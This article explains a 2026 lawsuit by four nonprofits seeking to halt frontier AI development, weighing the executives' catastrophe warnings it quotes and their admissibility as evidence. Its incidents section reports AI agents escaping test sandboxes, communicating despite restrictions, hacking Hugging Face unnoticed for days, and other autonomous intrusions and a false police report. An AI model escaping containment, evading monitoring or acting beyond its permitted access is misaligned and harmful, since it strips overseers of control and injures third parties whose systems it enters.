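# AI executives' warnings of catastrophe as evidence in the 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

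## The lawsuit and what it asks the court to do

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit organizations sued five of the largest developers of artificial intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court, a California trial court. They asked a judge to bar the companies from building or releasing AI systems more capable than the ones they already had. The case concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders and documents in the first pages of their complaint, warning that AI could cause mass death or the end of humanity. Much of the case depends on how a court can use those warnings.

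When the plaintiffs sued, the federal government had largely left AI companies to regulate themselves. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported for the Associated Press that President Trump had encouraged this approach and that Congress had stopped short of regulation, though the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections might change that. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks. The accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

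### The parties

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* began the case. The Fund's co-plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization; Heat Initiative, which works on online safety; and Future Tech Insights Inc., which operates as The Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who now has his own firm in Newark. He is not licensed in California, so he will need the court's permission to appear. Jason Harrow of the firm Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, both members of the California bar, joined him.

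The defendants are seven legal entities in five groups. For each group, the table lists the person or document whose warnings the plaintiffs quote in their opening paragraphs.

| Group | Entities sued | Source of the quoted warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Dario Amodei, chief executive; the company's filing with securities regulators |
| Google | Google LLC | A paper from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory |
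| Meta | Meta Platforms, Inc. | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC; OpenAI Foundation | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| SpaceX | SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC; SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX |

The plaintiffs quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg at length, but no executive is personally a defendant, and the plaintiffs seek nothing from the four men as individuals. They must therefore connect each man's words to a company before the words can count against it. The connection is closer in some cases than in others. Altman made the earliest of his quoted remarks in 2015, and the plaintiffs describe him in that passage as OpenAI's "now-CEO". Musk runs SpaceX, while the SpaceX entities in the suit are those that make up its AI division.

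Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on anything in the complaint.

### The two orders

The plaintiffs want an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. EconoTimes and Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentator's analysis of the 63-page complaint, describe its two parts in nearly the same terms:

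1. The defendants may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems as of November 12, 2026.
2. The defendants may not use AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research and development aimed at more capable systems.

News agencies summarized the request more loosely. Swenson wrote of a halt to "new AI models", and *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), a Reuters story published by Tuoi Tre News, described an order against further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The closer wording is narrower, and under it the companies could keep selling those products as they stood on the filing date. They could presumably also release a cheaper or faster model, provided it was no more capable than their best.

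Even so, the first order would be hard to apply. A new model can be better than its predecessor at writing software but no better at biology, so a judge would have to decide which improvements the order prohibits. The baseline is also unclear. If a company's "most capable system" includes models it had built but not released by November 12, it could release those models without violating the order, and the public would still see more capable AI. If only released systems count, the order would constrain the company immediately.

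The second order would forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human direction. It overlaps with the first, since a company that may not develop a more capable system has less use for AI systems that do research toward one. The second order would matter most if the court refused the first. A judge who thought a general freeze went too far could still forbid this method of research while letting human researchers continue.

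Other plaintiffs have asked for less. In September Florida's attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October a group of eight states sued OpenAI, seeking an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Both requests, as Tuoi Tre News reports them, include a condition that OpenAI could in principle meet. The two orders the nonprofits want, as reported, have no such condition, but they have the advantage that they would bind five competitors together. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to Florida that AI policy should apply to the whole industry and "not just one company", and the nonprofits' suit comes closer to doing that.

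Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions that the companies also face a separate lawsuit with the opposite complaint, in which the plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development.

### The legal basis

The plaintiffs sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which begins at section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The law lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it is not limited to disputes between competitors. A practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it breaks another law. "Unfair" is vaguer and can cover a harmful practice that no other law forbids.

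Hetzscholdt reads the complaint as resting on the first two words, "unlawful" and "unfair." Leaving out fraud makes sense given the rest of the case. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. The nonprofits argue nearly the opposite, that the companies truthfully warned the public of an enormous danger and went on building anyway.

The plaintiffs argue that the conduct is unlawful because it is a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. A familiar example is a factory that pollutes a town's air. Swenson summarizes the alleged interference as danger to public health and interference with the use of property such as computer systems. The property claim is easier to picture because the computers have owners who can say when an intruder got in, while the public health claim includes harms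 that have not happened.

Swenson also reports the plaintiffs' claim that they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that advancing AI threatens. This claim matters because a private party can sue under the UCL only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. A general fear of catastrophe, even if well founded, would not give these four organizations standing to sue.

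Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, the subject of the second order;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- putting advanced systems into use when they carry a risk of catastrophe;
- deploying systems that break into computers belonging to others;
- deploying systems that are able to get out of their developers' control.

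The plaintiffs define artificial general intelligence as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in most or all intellectual tasks.

These five practices are very different as legal targets. Hacking, the fourth, is already a crime when a person does it, so the plaintiffs can draw on existing law, though it may be hard to hold a developer responsible for an AI system's act. They have no comparable law for the second, building superintelligence. No one has built a superintelligence and injured somebody with it, so the plaintiffs need to show that the attempt is itself dangerous, and the developers' own predictions are an obvious source of evidence. The executives' warnings therefore bear mainly on the first three practices. For hacking and escape, the plaintiffs can point to incidents.

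### The incidents

The complaint begins with events in 2026 that the plaintiffs describe as loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. They allege that in July, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves instead of only answering questions) escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI, found routes to the open internet and hacked into "a third-party online platform". They say OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

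In that paragraph the plaintiffs leave the platform unnamed. Hetzscholdt identifies it as Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In Hetzscholdt's account, the agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations and found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. They then exploited vulnerabilities, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI acknowledged the incident, Hugging Face published its findings, and researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research investigated parts of it, so it is by far the best documented event in the complaint. But the agents got out during a test inside the company, and the fourth and fifth practices on the list concern *deploying* systems, so the plaintiffs will need "deploying" to cover a developer's own internal use.

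After July, according to the complaint, press reports had several of the companies investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of other autonomous cyberattacks and similar events. The plaintiffs give four examples:

- an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library;
- unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database;
- a false report to the Philadelphia Police Department;
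- the bypassing of a paywall to reach the State of Georgia's vote count data.

These incidents vary widely in seriousness. The first was only an attempt, and getting around a paywall is far less serious than a mass-casualty attack. The plaintiffs argue that in each case the system acted without human control, and that these systems are "the least capable they will ever be".

According to the articles in the plaintiffs' footnotes, OpenAI's systems were responsible for the New Mexico and Australian cases, and Anthropic's for those in Philadelphia and Georgia. Including the July escape, that makes three named incidents for OpenAI, two for Anthropic and none for Google, Meta or SpaceX. In the complaint's opening, the case against those last three companies rests almost entirely on what their leaders and researchers have said, plus the vague statement that "several" companies were investigating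 events. These three defendants would benefit most if a court gave the warnings little weight.

### Allegation and evidence

So far, everything in the complaint is an allegation, a statement of fact that a party makes at the start of a case and commits to proving later. Evidence is the testimony, documents and other material that a court accepts and weighs to decide whether the allegation is true. The plaintiffs' footnotes on the incidents cite the *New York Times*, the BBC, ABC News and Reuters. Citing news reports is normal in a complaint, but at a trial the plaintiffs would want the companies' own logs and reports, or witnesses from the organizations whose systems the agents entered.

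The same holds for the warnings, with an extra complication. When the plaintiffs write that a chief executive put the chance of disaster at some figure, they allege that he said it. A recording could prove that he did, but it would not show whether the figure is sound.

### The opening argument

Paragraphs 2 to 7 of the complaint contain the plaintiffs' reasoning in miniature. They state it as rhetoric, and in a slightly odd order, with the conclusion in the middle ("Defendants must be stopped" is the whole of paragraph 4). Put in the form of premises, it runs roughly as follows:

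The first premise is that the defendants say their technology poses catastrophic risks, including the death of every human being, and will soon begin to improve itself without human intervention.

Premise 2: The defendants "are not wrong". Science and independent experts support them.

The third premise is that the defendants do not fully understand their systems and have no reliable way to control them or realistic plan to prevent the harm.

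Premise 4: The defendants know this.

Conclusion: The defendants must be stopped.

The warnings supply the first premise and much of the fourth. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) centers on the plaintiffs' claim that the companies *knowingly* created technology that poses catastrophic risks. The warnings alone cannot supply the second premise, because an executive may sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone and be mistaken. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs therefore bring in outside experts to support that premise.

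Hetzscholdt, who finds the evidence of control problems credible and the existential claims speculative, objects to the third premise because he thinks the plaintiffs confuse incomplete understanding with a lack of meaningful control. Nobody can predict the behavior of aircraft or medicines with complete certainty either, but their makers are allowed to sell them because they can test, constrain and monitor the risks. The objection is fair against the "black box" part of the argument but weaker against the July incident, where, by the plaintiffs' account, the constraints failed and the monitoring failed for days.

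Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that a California judge has the power to order a halt, or that a halt at five American groups would remove the danger while developers elsewhere carried on. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation partly for fear of losing ground to China. The plaintiffs respond, at least in the passages the press has quoted, by rejecting the claim that someone will build the technology regardless. "No other industry", they write, may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". This is a reasonable point about a company's responsibility for its own conduct, but it does not show how much safer the public would be if the court granted the order.

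## The warnings the complaint quotes

The complaint quotes ten warnings in paragraphs 7 to 11. Elon Musk gave the oldest in October 2014. Anthropic filed the newest on November 10, 2026, two days before the plaintiffs sued. Some are remarks made on stage or in a television studio, and others come from documents that the writers had time to revise.

The plaintiffs' summary of the warnings looks too strong, because only one of the ten includes a number. In paragraph 2, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs write that the defendants "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, up to the death of every human being. Dario Amodei did assign odds, but to things going "really, really badly", which could mean many outcomes short of extinction. Sam Altman said AI would "probably" end the world, but he said it in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The other statements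 describe what AI might do, or what building it resembles, but give no likelihood of catastrophe.

For six of the ten statements, the plaintiffs cite a news story or magazine article instead of the original recording, transcript or paper. This is usually harmless, but in a few cases the quoted version differs from the original in wording or meaning.

### OpenAI

In early June 2015 Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, interviewed Altman on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which invests small sums in very young startups, and much of the conversation was about startups and investing. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015), published the same day, lists highlights of the interview. In one of them, Altman said "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and added that there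 would be great companies in the meantime.

The plaintiffs quote both halves, but their wording matches no single source. They cite SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research about an economist who tried to weigh AI-driven growth against the risk of extinction. There, Altman's sentence starts with "I think that" and has "sort of" before "lead". The plaintiffs leave out both phrases, as Weinberger does. Their second half follows the Stanford wording, "there will be great companies created", but omits its last words, "with serious machine learning". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* and Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay by someone who sued the company earlier, also include "I think" and "sort of". Altman therefore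 probably said those words, and Weinberger probably removed them. The change is small, but it makes an offhand remark look more like a considered forecast.

Accounts differ on whether Altman was joking. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, called the line "at least partially in jest", while the SIEPR article said he "did not appear to be joking". Amanda Caswell wrote in Tom's Guide that people who share the remark usually leave out the half about great companies. She argued that it was not a forecast, only an acknowledgment that powerful technologies bring both benefits and dangers, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the words "probably" and "most likely".

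 The half about great companies does not soften the claim much either, since it only describes what happens before the end.

The rest of the interview suggests that his worry was sincere, whatever his tone. He told Curtis that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. In *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, Galef (2015) noted that $100 billion was roughly 10,000 times the size of the institute's own grant program. The SIEPR article identifies the company he invested in as OpenAI, which is doubtful because OpenAI did not launch until December 2015.

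A defense lawyer could use other parts of the interview. Altman told Curtis that people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one because they react more to "theatrical extreme risk" than to slow, boring risk. He was talking about power stations, but the lawyer could argue that people react strongly to warnings about the end of the world for the same reason.

Altman had set out his reasons three months earlier, on February 25, in a post on his personal blog, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015). The plaintiffs quote the opening sentence of its argument, which calls superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Their ellipsis removes only an abbreviation and a footnote mark. In the next sentence, Altman wrote that he thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were "more certain to happen" but unlikely to kill every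 human being in the way a superhuman machine could. He was ranking threats largely by how bad they could get and did not call extinction probable, though a reader who sees only the quoted words may think he did.

The post also contains claims more alarming than the one the plaintiffs chose. Altman asked how humanity could survive the development of such a machine and answered that it "may not be possible". He wrote that a machine indifferent to people might wipe them out while pursuing some unrelated goal, because it needed resources they were using. He recalled from his time as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often satisfy their "fitness function", the measure a programmer tells them to maximize, in ways nobody predicted. He also wrote that recursive self-improvement, which the plaintiffs' second order would forbid, made it hard to say whether such machines were ten or a hundred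 years away.

He also hedged the warning, saying that superhuman machines were probably still some way off and that researchers had made little progress in forty years on the parts that seemed hardest, such as learning and creativity. In the follow-up post, he argued for government regulation, not a permanent halt.

The last Altman quotation is the least faithful of the ten. According to the plaintiffs, he said that he "prep[s] for survival" *due to* the risk of AI attacking us. They cite Tad Friend's October 2016 *New Yorker* profile of him, and SFist (2016), a San Francisco news site, reproduced the passage. Altman was telling a group from the startup Shyp about his hobbies: racing cars, flying rented planes and, as an "odd one", preparing for survival. When they looked bewildered, he explained that his friends, when drunk, talk about how the world will end. He first said that because a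 Dutch laboratory had made bird flu more contagious, the chance of a lethal synthetic virus being released within twenty years was "nonzero". The "other most popular scenarios", he said, were AI that attacks us and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources.

AI was one of three scenarios, and the virus was the one he dwelt on. His supplies fit that order, since antibiotics, gas masks and potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, wouldn't be much use against a hostile superintelligence. The plaintiffs could fairly say that AI was among his reasons for preparing, but they present it as the only one.

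This remark is more useful to them than the two from 2015 in one respect, because Altman had a post at OpenAI by then. Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016), which appeared a week before the profile, lists him as Y Combinator's president and OpenAI's co-chairman.

Altman kept warning after he became OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed it. About a week later Shin collected fifteen of Altman's anxious remarks and judged that he often expressed "real worry". It is a little strange that the plaintiffs open with remarks from 2015 and 2016, when he had said similar things as chief executive, the job that matters to their case.

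Altman has been less receptive to the idea of slowing down. On a podcast in July 2025, the comedian Theo Von asked him whether there should be some slowing (Fortune, 2025). Altman compared the situation among the leading companies to a race and said it mattered beyond its commercial stakes because today's values would have an influence for generations.

OpenAI also warned of the threats AI poses as a company in 2026, when it joined Anthropic and dozens of other technology firms in an open letter. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* recounts that Public Citizen, now one of the plaintiffs, responded by accusing the industry of hypocrisy for having spent years fighting regulation. The accusation is compatible with the lawsuit, because the companies' warnings could be true even if the companies are hypocritical.

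### Anthropic

In September 2025, at a Washington conference held by the news outlet Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. The plaintiffs cite a Yahoo News story and leave out what he said about the remaining 75%. Swenson's Associated Press report on the suit includes both parts of Amodei's estimate, a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes badly and a 3 in 4 chance that it goes well.

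The plaintiffs leave out Amodei's optimism. He expected a good outcome and thought it three times as likely as a terrible one. Readers can't infer this from the 25% chance he gave of things going really badly, because the other 75% could include many mediocre futures.

The larger difficulty is that "really, really badly" does not refer to a specific event. Extinction would certainly qualify, and a lasting dictatorship or a pandemic that killed tens of millions might too. A judge could not tell from the phrase how much of the 25% applies to each. Amodei had been somewhat clearer in a 2023 podcast interview, when he gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization. The later figure is at the top of that range, so he had not become less worried.

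The plaintiffs continue: "This threat, according to Amodei, includes the potential for a large-scale biological attack." Their footnote cites a Reuters report from July 25, 2023, the day Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. That was more than two years before he gave the 25% figure, so "this threat" joins two statements he made separately. He may well count a biological attack among the ways things could go badly, but the 2023 testimony cannot show what he had in mind in 2025.

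The testimony is more specific than the percentage. Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent about six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is hard to find in textbooks or through a search engine, and the models of 2023 could supply part of it, though unreliably. Extending the trend two or three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI systems would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. He was asking Congress for such safeguards, including a system for testing and auditing new models.

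The two or three years ended in July 2026. No such attack has occurred, but the forecast was about what AI would be able to do. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which biology was among his gravest concerns. Swenson also reports that some chief executives of AI companies now support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up, which is closer to the plaintiffs' position than anything the complaint quotes from Amodei.

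The remaining Anthropic warning comes from the company's own S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. On page 53 of the amended version of November 10, 2026, Anthropic refers to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". The claim that the harm might exceed what the entire insurance industry could underwrite is the plaintiffs' paraphrase, not a quotation.

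Federal rules require a company to tell investors in its S-1 about the main risks of buying its shares. Gaps in insurance are a standard entry, and because investors can sue over a risk the company left out, its lawyers have a strong reason to list too many. The quoted sentence describes how large the losses would be if a catastrophic incident occurred, not how likely one is. Insurers similarly exclude war from most ordinary policies because the losses could come all at once and overwhelm them, even when they don't expect a war.

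Still, this warning is the hardest to dismiss as careless talk. Anthropic wrote it for investors in the same week as the lawsuit, under rules that penalize false statements.

### SpaceX

Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014 while answering audience questions at a symposium of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department. The plaintiffs cite a CBS News report from a few days later. Musk was then chief executive of the rocket maker SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, and had no AI company of his own.

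The phrase is a figure of speech, but Musk was speaking literally just before it, when he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He then extended the image, saying that the stories always have a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. The plaintiffs could have made more use of this man. He represents a developer who overestimates his own safeguards, and the third premise of their argument is that the defendants have no reliable way to control what they build.

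About eight and a half years later, in April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that AI had the potential for "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs report this accurately, from a CNN story, but leave out his qualification. He said the potential existed however small one might think the probability was, and that the probability was not trivial. He was comparing AI with badly designed aircraft and badly made cars, which regulators already oversee, and he argued that AI needed oversight too.

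A few weeks before that interview, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter is closer to the first order the plaintiffs request than either of the remarks they quote, because it also took the best existing system as the ceiling, though only temporarily. In the same month he set up xAI, the AI company that SpaceX later bought. The tension was already clear in the headline of the CNN story in the plaintiffs' footnote, which describes Musk warning of destruction "even as he invests in it".

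In 2024 Musk said he probably agreed with an estimate of 10% or 20% for the chance that AI ends humanity, adding that the likely good outweighed the bad. In July 2025, when xAI launched its Grok 4 model, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that by November 22, 2026, ten days after the plaintiffs sued, Musk was boasting on X about SpaceX's superintelligence capabilities and plans. He did not retract his warnings in any of these statements. His estimate of the danger has stayed fairly high, but he has become more willing to live with it.

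### Google

Google is the only defendant whose executives the plaintiffs don't quote. The plaintiffs instead rely on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper that Google DeepMind researchers published in April 2025, which they cite through a Fortune story. They say Google DeepMind stated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause severe harms, "including harms that 'permanently destroy humanity'".

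In the paper, those last three words are an example of what counts as severe harm. The researchers covered only harms large enough to matter to humanity as a whole, and gave existential risks that permanently destroy humanity as a clear case. They wrote that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which less extreme harms count as severe. They stated separately that they expect AGI could pose a risk of severe harm.

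The plaintiffs have merged these two steps, but the combined claim does not follow from them. Storms can cause serious damage, and the loss of an entire city is serious damage, but that does not mean the next storm could destroy a city. The plaintiffs' reading does have some support, because people writing about the dangers of AGI would be unlikely to choose extinction as their example if they thought AGI could not cause it, and nothing in the paper rules it out. The complaint could fairly say that Google's researchers treat human extinction as one of the harms their work is meant to prevent, though they do not predict it or estimate its probability.

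The plaintiffs handle the date more carefully. The researchers wrote that they were highly uncertain about timing but found 2030 plausible, and the complaint keeps the word "plausibly." The researchers defined AGI as a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

The complaint quotes three words from the paper, which is mostly about prevention. The researchers concentrate on misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm, and misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and they propose defenses against both. Google can therefore answer the plaintiffs' claim that the defendants have no realistic plan by presenting the paper as one. The plaintiffs can reply that the researchers left many of the technical problems open.

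### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, who dislikes such warnings, gave the mildest of the ten. The plaintiffs quote him on "many important concerns", from the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biology to making sure that "humanity maintains control over superintelligence so it serves rather than endangers us". The quotations come from Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed as chief executive on August 10, 2026.

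In the original, Zuckerberg calls these concerns that "we are focused on addressing", and his list is longer. It starts with lost jobs and making sure that data centers benefit the towns around them. The plaintiffs' ellipsis omits government tyranny, surveillance and American leadership. The full sentence reads more like an outline of a policy essay, and it roughly is one, since he goes on to discuss the concerns one by one. But the ellipsis also removed the word "ultimately" before the clause about control, which the plaintiffs would have done better to keep.

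Early in the essay, Zuckerberg complained that talk among AI developers was "so filled with doom". He wrote that he did not understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance would rush to build it. The plaintiffs could ask Altman and Amodei much the same question.

His own theory is that safety comes from a balance of power. He rejects the idea that engineers could perfect a single benevolent superintelligence, because people's values conflict and no system could serve them all. He thinks everyone should have one instead. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but that justice would be fairer than it is now if everybody had one. Before publication, he told Axios that this was "definitely a different view" from what others in the industry were saying (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).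 Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when recent incidents had raised the question of whether anyone could control the systems at all.

The objection is a good one, but Zuckerberg did discuss loss of control, and later passages in his essay would serve the plaintiffs better than the sentence they quoted. He wrote that AI might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril". He was more concrete about recursive self-improvement, writing that a system that worked on its own efficiency might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. Running on a small share of the world's computing power, it could then outweigh everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He added that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is by definition advancing its own goals.

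But he also wrote that a laboratory that refused to give its AI substantial computing power for self-improvement would "inherently fall behind". He therefore concluded that Meta and others should devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive and keep the significant majority for people's own goals. A chief executive is describing his intention to do what the plaintiffs' second order would prohibit, in the same essay where he explains how it could go wrong. That seems much more relevant to a court considering the order than a list of concerns.

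He was less worried than Amodei about biological weapons. He asked for humility because there are few precedents, and noted that people have been able to synthesize harmful compounds for decades, yet this has rarely become a serious problem. He said the industry should adjust if harmful examples began to appear.

Zuckerberg has mostly grown more confident over time. In a July 2025 essay on "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks (Fortune, 2025). (To open-source a model is to publish it so that anyone can download and modify it.) By August 2026 he was calling open-source AI a force for safety and promising that Meta would soon resume releasing such models.

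In mid-September, eight weeks before the plaintiffs sued, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote on X that laboratories already had strong reasons to be careful, because customers would not want agents that disobeyed them and the companies would face "significant liability if their models cause harm". He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for competitors to do the same. He also repeated Meta's commitment to spend most of its computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement".

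Meta's strongest warning came on November 22, 2026, ten days after the complaint. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on X after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and described guiding the AI model Claude through it. Giella reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He also criticized others in the industry for the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. The plaintiffs had attacked the same idea of inevitability in the complaint. Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives people more agency, though he did not ask for a halt. Zuckerberg has broadly the same goal, but Wang expressed far less confidence than Zuckerberg that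 humans would stay in charge.

### The ten statements compared

The table follows the order of the complaint. Roles are those the speakers held at the time.

| Statement | Date | Role | Form | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will "probably most likely" end the world | June 2015 | Altman, president of Y Combinator | On-stage interview | Probability in words, perhaps half in jest |
| Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | February 25, 2015 | Altman, president of Y Combinator | Personal blog post | Possibility, ranked largely by severity |
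| Altman "prep[s] for survival" | October 2016 | Altman, president of Y Combinator and co-chairman of OpenAI | Remark in a magazine profile | Possibility, one of three scenarios |
| 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Conference interview | Numerical probability of an undefined outcome |
| AI could enable a large-scale biological attack | July 25, 2023 | Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Senate testimony | "Substantial" risk within two to three years, absent safeguards |
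| Insurers may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident | November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, as a company | Securities filing | Possibility, about the size of the loss |
| Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | October 2014 | Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | Answer at a public symposium | Figure of speech |
| AI has the potential for "civilization destruction" | April 2023 | Musk, chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | Television interview | Possibility, with a "non-trivial" probability |
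| Severe harms include those that "permanently destroy humanity" | April 2025 | Google DeepMind researchers | Research paper | Example of a category of harm |
| Humanity must keep control of superintelligence so that it does not endanger us | August 10, 2026 | Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | Essay on the company's website | Possibility, one of several concerns |

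## Whether the warnings are admissible as the companies' own statements

If the case reached trial, the companies' lawyers would probably object to most of these warnings as hearsay. Section 1200 of California's Evidence Code defines hearsay as evidence of a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Altman's 2015 remark is hearsay if the plaintiffs offer it to prove that AI will probably end the world, but not if they offer it for certain other purposes.

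The hearsay rule exists mainly because lawyers can't cross-examine a speaker who isn't in court about how he arrived at a prediction or whether he meant it. Journalists still disagree about whether Altman was joking, and a court couldn't tell from the quotation alone.

The plaintiffs have an answer in section 1220 of the code, a broad exception that lets one side use a statement against the party who made it. Lawyers call such statements party admissions. The official comments of 1965, reproduced in Ford Motor Company's *Motion for Judicial Notice* (2020), justify the exception on the grounds that a party cannot complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and that it can still deny or explain what it said.

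A statement can be a party admission even if it was not a confession or against the speaker's interest when he made it. Section 1230, a separate exception for statements against interest, applies only if the speaker is unavailable as a witness and the statement was so damaging to him financially, legally or socially when he made it that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it. A speaker counts as unavailable if the court cannot compel him to attend, so Musk, who lives in Texas, might qualify. But it is hard to argue that his "summoning the demon" remark damaged him, or that the other executives' warnings damaged them, so section 1230 is unlikely to help the plaintiffs much.

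Party admissions also help a case built on forecasts because, according to the comment on section 1220, a party's statement can be admitted even if the court would not allow the party to make it from the witness stand. If the plaintiffs called Amodei and asked him for the odds of disaster, Anthropic's lawyers could object that he was guessing about something no one can observe. That objection is much weaker against a figure he has already given in public, although a judge could still exclude the figure under other rules as speculative or unfairly prejudicial.

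Section 1220 covers only a party's own statements, and the defendants are companies. Anthropic's S-1 qualifies easily because it is the company's own filing. The other statements on the list came from people who are not defendants, so the plaintiffs must show that each person was speaking for a defendant company.

### Authority to speak

The main basis for admitting the warnings is the authorized admission. Under California's *Evidence Code section 1222* (1965), the hearsay rule does not exclude a statement offered against a party if that party had authorized the speaker to make statements for it on that subject. The side offering the statement must also present enough evidence to support a finding of that authority, either beforehand or, if the judge allows, later in the trial.

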